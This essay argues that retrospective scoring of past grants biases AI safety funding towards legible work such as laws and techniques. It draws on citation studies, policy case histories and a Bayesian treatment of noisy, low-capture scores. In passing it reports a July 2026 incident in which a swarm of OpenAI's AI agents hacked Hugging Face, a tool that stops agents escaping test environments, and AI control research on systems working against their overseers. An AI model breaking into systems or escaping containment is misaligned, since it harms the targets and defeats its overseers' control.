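# How scoring past impact can bias AI safety funding towards traceable work

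## Retrospective scoring and the argument that it misdirects funding

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, divides the work into three areas, according to *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a My Research Connect listing for grant applicants. Technical researchers try to make AI systems more trustworthy, controllable and aligned (roughly, pursuing what people intend). Governance and policy specialists work out rules and institutions for developing AI responsibly. Capacity builders run courses, fellowships and events that bring people into the field.

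Outside the AI companies, philanthropists pay for much of AI safety work, and many of them review what their money achieved. Retrospective scoring means rating past work by how much evaluators think it changed outcomes. Funders and researchers can then use the ratings to decide what to support next. But evaluators can trace a law or an adopted technique to its source more easily than a change in how people think, so laws and techniques may score higher regardless of their worth.

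### Who pays, and why they look back

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but it now seeks other donors too, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives this as the reason for the new name. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The table lists these figures alongside estimates for other funders from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field.

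| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Staff find most grants through their own research |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Staff advise large donors and recommend grants to them |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; new to AI safety grants |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Staff find most grants through their own research |
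| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Part-time recommenders advise; Jaan Tallinn provides the money |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Individual "regrantors" each make their own grants, in public |

The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. Even so, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of what the funders it lists expect to give in 2026.

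The table omits the Long-Term Future Fund because its managers closed it in 2026. The fund gave small sums to individuals and new projects, and since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, more than four times the older fund's total, for a single new organisation, Resolution, which will work on alignment research.

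The simplest reason to review past grants is that people who handle other people's money owe some account of it. A departing chair of the Long-Term Future Fund cited transparency towards donors and grantees when introducing *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which covers the fund's history and impact. The new Transformative AI Fund's team has promised quarterly reports that include an impact assessment, and asks readers to judge it by those reports.

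Past results also help donors decide whom to trust. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the outgoing managers explains that the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it has yet to earn. Similarly, in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, declines to apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one and says it is changing its recommendations.

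Funders also hope to learn from scoring past grants. The Transformative AI Fund's team expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. A grantmaker who could work out what past successes had in common would choose better next time. This need is growing. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away tens of billions of dollars within several years, and a tiny number of advisers able to vet the options. Advisers with so little time have good reason to rely on whatever evidence is quickest to read.

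### What a score tries to measure

Ideally, a score would measure counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose a $25,000 grant lets someone run a pilot project. If nobody else would have funded it, the pilot happened only because of the grant, but if another funder would have stepped in three months later, the grant only made it happen three months sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so the evaluator has to estimate it. This is harder in AI safety because the result that people in the field care about most is a catastrophe not happening.

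Some effects are easier to pin down than others. A traceable effect is one that an evaluator can link to a particular piece of work with evidence. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, and OpenAI, whose agents they were, brought in Redwood Research as one of two key outside organisations, as Smith reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and still finances it. Every link in that chain, from the funder to the organisation to the investigation, has a name attached. (Whether some other group would have done the job equally well is a separate matter, and the trace does not settle it.)

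Redwood's staff also did early work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even when they may be working against their overseers. That research, along with many other papers, talks and conversations, may have changed how engineers at several companies think about the systems they run. This effect would be diffuse, meaning it is spread over many people or years and has many contributors, so nobody can show that one piece of work caused it.

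Evaluators cannot observe counterfactual impact, so they measure a proxy instead. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, describe their own dollar totals as "a proxy" for how many promising opportunities they are finding.

Goodhart's law describes a well-known way that proxies go wrong. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Later writers have split the law into four variants. *Effective Altruism's Blind Spot* (Koch and Klop, 2026) retells an old story that illustrates the general idea. French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, so residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, or bred rats to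 collect more bounties.

### Legibility

Discussions of this problem use the word "legible", which here means easy for an outsider to understand and check. The usage comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His short version of the argument, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), begins with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well for locals but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, because four other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. The road is therefore officially named Route 77, which a stranger can use without knowing the area, although the name doesn't indicate where the road goes.

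Scott's main cautionary example is forestry. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured state forests by a single number, the revenue they could extract each year. This left out fodder, thatch, fruit, medicines and kindling, along with nearly every plant and animal in the woods. Foresters then replanted to suit that measure, with one species, all the same age, in straight rows. Yields were steady for nearly a century. But the new forests were far more vulnerable to disease and storms, and growth fell steeply once the trees had exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up.

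The accounts first omitted some of the forest's value, and people later remade the forest to fit the accounts. Retrospective scoring can go wrong in the same two stages. An evaluator may overlook what a training programme achieved, and researchers may then stop running such programmes because they score badly. The Cato Unbound essay gives a smaller example of people adapting to a measure. France taxed doors and windows, which assessors counted to estimate the size of a house. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered.

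How far Scott's argument applies to philanthropy is debatable. The political scientist David Laitin, reviewing the book in 1999, complained that its evidence was selective, and a writer who can choose from all of history can always find a few disasters that fit. The worst of those disasters also required force. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on the book, attributes them to a combination of epistemic arrogance and authoritarian power. A foundation can't force researchers to comply, and those who dislike one funder's criteria can apply to another. But Scott meant his conclusions to cover large companies as well as states, and researchers seem to have fewer alternatives in a field where one organisation supplies over half the money.

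A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum later sorted impact into three grades. Legible impact is easy to measure, and a shared model connects the measure to good outcomes. Examples are lives saved, money donated and, for an individual, academic citations. Impact is semi-legible if the measurement is fuzzy or people have little confidence in the model, as with claims of research progress or social standing among one's peers. Illegible impact is very hard to measure, or no agreed model links it to anything. An example is supporting a depressed friend who then recovers, finds a better job and gives more to charity. Legibility in this scheme depends partly on agreement. Citations count as legible because people accept, perhaps wrongly, that they are a sign of good work.

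Writers describe impact, outputs and problems as legible, and it is easy to confuse the three. If an AI company adopts a monitoring technique and credits the paper that proposed it, the paper has had legible impact. Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress, has legible outputs because anyone can look up what it has produced, but the publications alone do not show whether any official or executive acted differently after reading them. A legible problem is one whose importance outsiders easily understand, such as AI agents breaking into a company's servers.

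Legibility bias is the tendency to rate work higher because its effects are easier to see, even if they are no larger. It can mislead an evaluator who has a complete list of past projects. Survivorship bias occurs when the list is incomplete because people have remembered the successes and forgotten the rest. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 reconstruction of the field's history from 323 documented events, is partly an attempt to recover research directions that faded out.

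### The argument

The case against retrospective scoring in AI safety has four premises.

1. Some kinds of work leave fewer traces than other kinds that are worth just as much.
2. Evaluators score effects they cannot trace as small or absent.
3. Scores steer money and effort.
4. The untraced value is large enough to matter.

If all four hold, scoring distorts present priorities and pulls them towards traceable work.

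An example with invented numbers shows why the argument needs its first two premises. Suppose a new safety technique is worth 6 units and a training programme is worth 10. The share of a kind of work's true value that an evaluation detects is its capture rate. If the capture rate is 50 per cent for both, the scores are 3 and 5, and the programme still ranks first, because undercounting both by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. If the rate is 90 per cent for the technique and 30 per cent for the programme, the scores are 5.4 and 3, and the technique ranks first. An evaluator who knew both rates could divide them out and recover the true values of 6 and 10, so uneven traces distort the ranking only if evaluators also treat what they failed to detect as small or missing.

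A critic can deny any of the premises. Perhaps ideas and training leave plenty of traces for an evaluator who interviews the people they reached. Perhaps experienced evaluators already give higher scores to work whose effects are hard to see, to make up for what they miss. Scores may also have little influence on where the money goes. For example, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It did so twelve days after the first conversation, when the institute had no past results to score.

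A programme with no visible effects may have had none, or it may have had bad effects that went untraced. Koch and Klop describe a cash-transfer programme in the Philippines that World Bank evaluators judged a success after stunting fell by 40 per cent among the children of families who received the money. Other World Bank researchers later found that food prices had risen in remote villages where many residents were getting cash, and that stunting among the children of non-recipients had gone up by 34 per cent, which cancelled out nearly all of the gain.

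## Why ideas, training and norms leave fewer traces than laws and techniques

Suppose a philanthropist funded a research fellowship in 2021. One of the fellows later joined an AI company, where in 2026 she built a tool that stops AI agents from escaping their test environments. A reviewer who looked at the fellowship in 2023 would have found almost nothing. A reviewer today would find the tool among the company's achievements, but would also find that a dozen colleagues worked on it, and could not count the escapes it prevented. The engineer herself may have forgotten which seminar gave her the idea. The tool is much easier to review than the fellowship, because people at the company know who wrote it and when they started using it.

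The first premise of the case against scoring is that ideas, training and norms generally lose their traces more often than laws and techniques of equal value. The evidence is much stronger for some ways of losing a trace than for others.

### Delay

Science has the best data on delay, because every citation has a date. To test whether unusually new work gets noticed later than other work, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted fifteen years of citations to 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all fields. They measured novelty separately from success, using each article's reference list. A pair of journals in the list counted as new if no article since 1980 had cited the two together. The article's novelty score is the sum of 1 − s over all its new pairs, where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two journals' citation patterns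 had been in the previous three years, so less similar pairs add more to the score.

One of the articles, by Peter Klein and his colleagues, reported how valproic acid, an old epilepsy drug, acts on cells. They worked this out by connecting research on the drug with research on how cells switch genes on and off. They cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs, nine of them new. The resulting score of 6.89 put the article in the top 1 per cent of its field, which Wang and colleagues call "highly novel". Articles with at least one new pair but a lower score are "moderately novel", and 89 per cent of articles had no new pair.

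The table compares novel articles with those that made no new combination, after adjusting for field, length of reference list and authorship.

| | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of reaching the top 1% by citations after 15 years | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from the article's own field | 11% lower | No clear difference |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
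| Odds of landing in the bottom 10% and not the middle 80% | No clear difference | 15% higher |
| Years of citations needed before they are clearly more likely to reach the top 1% | 9 | 4 |

In citation counts covering less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1 per cent. Evaluators of researchers and institutions usually look at about the last three years, according to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, although mathematics and the humanities need about seven. Impact factor, another common early signal, measures how often people cite a journal's recent articles, and it was 17 per cent lower for the journals that published highly novel articles.

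This is unusually direct support for the premise, because the same measure, applied later, ranks the neglected work higher. That answers the usual objection that work without traces was worth less. The advantage is modest, though. If 1 in 100 ordinary articles reaches the top 1 per cent, odds 57 per cent higher mean that about 1.6 in 100 highly novel articles do. Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if another article repeated it within three years. They did this to exclude trivial pairings, and they checked their results against other choices, but the rule also excludes new ideas that nobody picked up in that time.

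Expert readers may recognise novel work before citation counts reflect it. *Is novel research worth doing?* found that reviewers at 49 journals did not substantially mark down the more novel submissions, and that editors, particularly at *Cell*, preferred them. The paper acknowledges that research on funding competitions suggests the opposite. Even readers who recognise that a paper is novel can't tell what it will lead to.

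Some delays are far longer. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite a great deal. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century. They drew a straight line on a graph of each paper's yearly citations, from its first year to its best year, and measured how far the real count fell below that line. Their "beauty coefficient" is

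$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,\,c_t\}}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the year of the peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations until ten arrive in year 10, its best year, scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, which is enough for the top 1 per cent. The extreme cases score in the thousands. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing data, has a coefficient of 3,978 and "awoke" in 2002. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics awoke in 1994.

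Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so late recognition is a matter of degree. But nearly 90 per cent of the papers had already passed their citation peak and declined steeply. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan, the Dutch researcher who coined the term "sleeping beauties", repeats his earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper's chance of later recognition drops rapidly with time. An evaluator who dismisses projects with no visible impact will therefore be right about most of them. The few mistakes may be serious, though, and the evaluator can't identify them from the early record.

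### Benefits that appear in other people's results

Late recognition tends to come from other fields. Among the top thousand sleeping beauties, about 80 per cent drew at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The table shows a similar pattern for highly novel articles. Even after fifteen years, they did no better than others in their own field, but they had nearly double the odds of a big success in other fields. A funder who asked only specialists in the author's field would have missed this advantage.

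One of these papers also shows why late popularity is weak evidence of counterfactual impact. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of conflict in a small group, with a map of the friendships in it. Few people noticed the paper for about thirty years, until the network scientists Girvan and Newman used his map to test a method for finding communities in networks, and others followed. The paper is now famous in a field that barely existed when Zachary wrote it. But if he had never published it, Girvan and Newman would presumably have tested their method on some other group.

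Organisations lose credit in much the same way. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), give the example of *The American Prospect*, a political magazine that worked hard to train young writers and regularly lost them to better-known employers. Those employers got the credit for the writers' later successes, while the magazine was left with high staff turnover. AI safety fellowships and courses are designed to send their graduates to other organisations, such as AI companies and government offices, so most of the credit for what the programmes achieve goes elsewhere. A programme can still count its graduates and list where they work, but that gives little evidence of what they do differently because of the programme.

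### Prevented events and forgotten sources

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and cut off researchers' access to it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nobody can observe a second break-in that this may have prevented. Doctors can estimate how many infections a vaccine prevents by comparing people who had it with people who didn't, but for rare accidents with a new technology there is no such comparison group and hardly any record of how often they would otherwise occur.

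Laws and techniques have this problem too, since they are also often meant to prevent things, but they can leave records of the preventive work itself. A safety law has a text and a date, and a monitoring tool can log the attempts it blocked. If engineers come to regard it as reckless to give an untested agent access to the internet, they don't do it when the norm is working, and most of them don't even consider it, so there is nothing to log. This argument is based on how records get made, and the loss would be hard to quantify.

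People also forget where they got their ideas. The sociologist Robert Merton called one version of this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. Pearson's paper is probably an example. Statisticians had been using principal component analysis for decades before 2002, so the paper's "awakening" probably reflects a change in whom they cited rather than when the method became useful. The same goes for Fisher's exact test, a staple of statistics courses whose original paper also has a high beauty coefficient. Some sleeping beauties were therefore influential long before they were widely cited. Citations can also overstate influence, since academics say, when surveyed, that more than half the papers they cite had only a minor influence on them.

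The citation studies can't measure the most diffuse effects. Every success in them eventually gathered citations, so they miss ideas that spread through conversations and never did. They also compare papers with other papers, whereas the premise compares a technique with, say, a training programme. The studies show that a common kind of evaluation undervalues some good work for several years. It is reasonable to suspect that training and norms fare worse, since they don't appear in reference lists at all, but the studies don't show this.

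### Visible wins with uncertain causes

Teles and Schmitt doubt that it is easy to say why a law passed, even though everyone can see that it did. They compare two American campaigns that culminated in 2010.

The Affordable Care Act resulted from a campaign for health care reform that had been running for decades and had failed badly in the early 1990s. Its supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions, grassroots organising and persuading television producers to include stories about people without insurance. Foundations brought small businesses, which might have blocked a bill, to round tables with reformers. Think tanks had a workable plan ready for the presidential candidates.

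Environmentalists spent more than ten years on cap-and-trade, a scheme in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Their bill never reached the Senate floor, even though they had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a long media campaign that extended to children's cartoons, support from large businesses, and many well-funded groups that agreed on one strategy.

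Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference between the health and climate campaigns may have been mostly luck, though an evaluator looking back from 2011 would have been tempted to study the first for lessons and the second for mistakes. Two campaigns are too few to settle the point, and these two sought very different things and faced different opponents. Teles and Schmitt also weren't neutral. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, they explain that they wanted to help people resist donors who demanded proof that advocacy would work. Still, the comparison shows how little can be inferred from a win alone. In the interview, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and one spin a day. Advocates have to load the bullet, but chance mostly decides when the gun goes off, and he thinks people almost always read too much into the day it does.

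Credit is also hard to divide because so many people contribute. Research at Dartmouth College on containing medical costs contributed to health reform, as did political organising unrelated to health. Yet several groups will claim to have been the decisive force behind any law. Failures can also mislead. The Equal Rights Amendment never entered the US constitution, but the campaign for it led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Small wins can do harm by convincing politicians that they have dealt with a problem or by rousing the opposition.

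All this weakens the assumption that laws leave good traces. For many laws, the best available evidence of what caused them is the word of people who want the credit. Suppose a law is worth 10 units and four groups each convince their own funder that they were decisive. The funders together record 40 units, which is a capture rate of 400 per cent. The training programme in the earlier example was also worth 10 units, but it scored 3. The law outranks the programme partly because evaluators miss what the programme did and partly because they count the law four times. (Teles and Schmitt's answer is to evaluate organisations over the long term instead of individual campaigns.)

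Techniques are easier to trace than laws. Engineers who adopt a published method usually know which paper or code they took it from, and they can often say what they were using before. The contrast with ideas and norms is therefore stronger for techniques than for laws. A law has a signing date, but its causes are often as diffuse as those of a norm.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Promises by AI companies raise the same difficulties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, linked the development of more capable models to the company's safety measures and included a pledge to pause if those measures fell behind. A reviewer in 2024 could have scored the pledge as a clear success for people who had argued for such commitments, because it was public, specific and dated, and it bound one of the leading companies.

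Anthropic then rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new terms the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reviewer in March 2026 might therefore have scored the same achievement close to zero.

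The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 was celebrated as a success but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation lasted despite strong early opposition. The political scientist Eric Patashnik calls this difference "policy durability", and no one can measure it on the day a policy passes. Early scores therefore overrate some traceable work, just as they underrate novel research.

Credit for the pledge is hard to assign. Anthropic's own staff wrote it, outside researchers had argued for commitments of this kind, and philanthropists had paid some of those researchers. An evaluator could have read the text in an afternoon, but would have needed the recollections of the people involved to learn why it was there. It is even harder to establish what the pledge achieved while it lasted. A promise to pause has its direct effect only if the company reaches the point of pausing. Before that, it might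 have led Anthropic to spend more on safeguards, or made it easier for staff elsewhere to ask for similar promises. Those diffuse effects could outlast the pledge, so whatever lasting value this seemingly traceable win had may have come from effects that nobody can trace.

### The letter with 1,171 names

Five months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies. As of 29 July, it had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research. They also observe that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which is close to the reasoning behind the dropped pledge. Someone who spent years promoting pause pledges could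 see the statement as a defeat, because the signatories no longer expect companies to act alone, or as a success, because so many of them now want the means to act together.

Even the content of the shift is easy to get wrong. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, opens by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Nolan points out that the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that many of those he had spoken to don't want a pause. More than a thousand people put their names to the narrower opinion that it should be possible to slow down if necessary.

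Somebody drafted the AI workers' letter, and employees at OpenAI and Anthropic circulated it before its release, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. The opinion behind it has no such author, and several people and events may have contributed to it. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* mentions Anthropic's suggestion in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, calls by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an international watchdog, and the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter came out. The hack rattled Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he later said that the industry might have to pace development. If the hack was the main cause, a few misbehaving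 agents did more to spread this norm than any advocate. The AI researcher David Krueger guesses that many signatories were moved by a general unease with many sources.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits the letter's wording for much of its support. The drafters wrote of "pacing" instead of the pause earlier campaigners had called for, asked for preparation rather than action, and left out the most frightening scenarios, so people with different views could sign. If he is right, many signatories may have held this opinion for some time, and the letter revealed their views more than it changed them. The letter could still have had an effect. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed, wrote that the statement helps to create common knowledge, meaning that people who share a view also learn that others share it.

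To learn what persuaded the letter's signatories, a reviewer could ask them or read the comments that 76 of them left. Matthew Rahtz of Google mentions three years of evaluating AI capabilities and his shock at the recent pace. Edward Hughes of Inherent quotes the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg by name. Leo Gao of OpenAI warns of an "intelligence explosion" without mentioning I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the phrase in 1965. Hardly anyone who uses the phrase mentions him. A reviewer who relied only on the comments would give Kranzberg some credit for the letter but none to Good.

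The date of a review matters as much as its method. If a series of workshops had been teaching AI company staff about these risks since 2018, a reviewer in June 2026 would have found little public sign that it had changed anyone's mind. In August the same reviewer could have looked for former participants among the more than a thousand names on the letter, though the workshops had not changed. The hack might have led to the letter without the workshops, or staff might have taken the hack so seriously because they had already learned to see such an event as a warning. If the letter needed both the workshops and the hack, a reviewer who works out the counterfactual impact of each will credit the whole letter twice, because it would not have appeared if either had been missing.

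## How an unseen effect gets scored as no effect

A reviewer who finds no sign that a series of workshops changed anyone's mind still has to enter a score. The second premise of the case against scoring is that this score will be close to zero. Good work can score near zero because the reviewer's methods pick up only a small share of what workshops achieve (a low capture rate), or because scores vary so much at random that a zero is weak evidence about any one project (noise). Evaluators can reduce noise by collecting more scores, but this doesn't raise a low capture rate.

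### Low capture rates

Suppose policy work and training programmes each truly produce 10 units of value per $1 million. Evaluation captures 80 per cent of that value for policy work and 20 per cent for training, so the scores are 8 and 2. A funder who trusts these scores will think policy work is four times as cost-effective. Reviewing a hundred more training programmes would only make the funder more confident in the score of 2.

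Dividing each score by its capture rate would restore both to 10, but the evaluator can't measure a capture rate without knowing the true value, which is what they are trying to find out. If the rate for training could equally well be 10 or 40 per cent, its corrected value is either 20 or 5, which makes training either twice or half as good as policy work.

Averaging the two possibilities gives 12.5, slightly in favour of training, but the average depends heavily on the lower guess of the capture rate. If that guess were 5 per cent instead of 10, the corrected values would be 40 and 5, and the average would rise to 22.5. A defender of training could reach almost any figure by proposing a small enough capture rate. A programme that scored exactly 0 would also still score 0 after dividing by the capture rate.

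We don't know how much of the true value of AI safety training surveys capture. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact had asked participants to judge it for themselves. Some graduates will credit a course for a job they would have got anyway, while others will have forgotten what it taught them, so these surveys could overstate the true value or greatly understate it.

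### Noisy scores

Noise pushes scores up as often as down. To see how an evaluator should allow for it, let $V$ be a project's true value and $X = V + \varepsilon$ its score, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error that averages zero. Before seeing the score, the evaluator expects projects of this kind to be worth $\mu$ on average, with variance $\sigma_V^2$. This expectation is called the prior. The error has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then by Bayes' theorem the probability of each possible value $v$, given a score of $x$, is proportional to

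$$\exp\left[-\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_V^2}-\frac{(x-v)^2}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is quadratic in $v$, so the result is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x-v)/\sigma_\varepsilon^2=(v-\mu)/\sigma_V^2$, and solving for $v$ gives the best estimate:

$$\hat v=\mu+r(x-\mu),\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

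Here $r$ is the reliability of the score, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. The formula shrinks the score towards the prior mean, and shrinks it further when the score is less reliable. Truman Kelley published the formula in 1927 as a way to estimate a pupil's true ability from a test result, as Wainer recounts in *Kelley's Paradox* (2000).

If the prior mean is 10 and a project shows no effect, its score is 0 and the best estimate of its impact is 10 + r(0 − 10), where r is the score's reliability. If r is 0.8, the estimate is 2, so the evaluator is right to think the project mostly failed. If r is 0.2, the estimate is 8, and the evaluator should barely change their mind. An evaluator who writes down 0 in both cases is treating the score as perfectly reliable.

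Real scores seem to be closer to the unreliable end. In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) looked at 716 biomedical papers that two experts had each rated independently on a four-point scale. The experts gave the same rating 47 per cent of the time, compared with the 40 per cent expected by chance. If each rating is merit plus random error, the correlation between the two experts' ratings, which was 0.36, equals the reliability of a single rating. The journal's prestige may have influenced both experts, and controlling for the journal lowers the reliability to about 0.15. At these reliabilities, the best estimate for a project that scored 0 against a prior mean of 10 would still be between 6.4 and 8.5.

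The experts' reliance on journals is a sign of legibility bias. In a second, larger set of papers, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki compared those with 90 to 110 citations. Experts were about ten times as likely to call a paper "exceptional" if it came from one of the most prestigious journals as if it came from a much less prestigious one. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in merit between papers with similar citation counts, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

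Evaluators of AI safety grants have also struggled to be consistent. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate the relative counterfactual value of nine grants made four years earlier. Five of them used two methods, comparing pairs of grants in an app and building a tree of comparisons around a few reference grants. Each method produced a range that the researcher was 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. In 19 of 45 cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes similar inconsistency among six researchers who compared 15 research documents. These judgements took a few hours at most, and Sempere recommends slower methods for important decisions.

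After an hour's discussion, the researchers in Sempere's experiment mostly agreed. He considers this a weak sign of accuracy, since it could also reflect social pressure. Even if they had agreed independently, that would be evidence only that their ratings contained little random error. Averaging three independent ratings cuts the variance of that error to a third, which would raise a reliability of 0.36 to about 0.63. But if all three raters miss the same 80 per cent of what a training programme achieved, they will agree and their average will still be far too low.

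Shrinkage also lowers high scores, which gives funders a legitimate reason to prefer work they can measure. Suppose a technique scores 20 with a reliability of 0.8, and a training programme scores 22 with a reliability of 0.2. If the prior mean is 10 for both, the best estimates are 18 for the technique and 12.4 for the programme. A funder looking for outstanding successes, as the Transformative AI Fund is, should pick the technique despite its lower score. Adjusting correctly for noise therefore makes hard-to-measure work less likely to be written off as a failure, but also less likely to be picked out as a success.

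### When finding nothing is informative

The formula assumes bell curves, but grants may not follow them. Many of Sempere's researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant. A simpler model fits this pattern better. In it, 100 of 1,000 projects are worth 100 units each and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is again 10. The model also assumes that evaluators never mistake a failure for a success but sometimes overlook a success.

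If they detect 80 per cent of the successes, 920 projects show no effect, and 20 of those are hidden successes. The average value of a project with no visible effect is 2,000 ÷ 920, or about 2.2. If they detect only 20 per cent, 980 projects show no effect, 80 of those are hidden successes, and the average is about 8.2. These averages are close to the 2 and 8 from the bell curves, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

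The more likely a real effect is to leave evidence, therefore, the more strongly a lack of evidence suggests that there was no effect. In the first case, a project that achieved nothing is certain to show no effect, while a successful one has a 20 per cent chance of showing none, so the project that achieved nothing is five times as likely to show no effect. In the second case, it is only 1.25 times as likely. Finding nothing is also stronger evidence after a thorough search. Finding nothing on a fellowship's website is weak evidence that the fellowship failed, while finding nothing after interviewing every former fellow and their employers would be much stronger.

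In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer objects that this rule doesn't fit how scientists behave. Researchers who study the distant past often draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they didn't much expect to find any. He argues that this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A grant evaluator could likewise treat a blank result as a reason to check whether former fellows would remember what influenced them, or whether enough time has passed for effects to appear. But Brewer's account doesn't supply the estimate that a funder needs to make a decision this month.

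In Sempere's experiment, one participant judged a fellowship for AI researchers to be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as a series of seminars on AI policy at the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, and noted that the seminars had "no legible output". The participant considered whether the seminars had influenced someone important, but thought it unlikely. That could be right, but policy seminars mostly work by influencing the people who attend them, so a lack of published output is poor evidence of failure.

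Other judgements in the experiment count against the premise. One researcher gave 71 per cent of the total value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Sempere also rated that grant highly, mainly because Allan Dafoe, who had led the research, later took a senior strategy and governance job at Google DeepMind. People credited this indirect effect generously, but unlike the seminars' effects, it could be tied to a named person and his job. The premise may therefore hold for influence that no one can attach to a person, but much less for indirect influence in general. Six researchers and nine grants are too few to be confident of that.

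### Priors learned from biased scores

An evaluator who faces both errors should correct for the capture rate before allowing for noise. If $c$ is the capture rate, the score is $X = cV + \varepsilon$, and the same derivation gives

$$\hat v=\mu+r\left(\frac{x}{c}-\mu\right)$$

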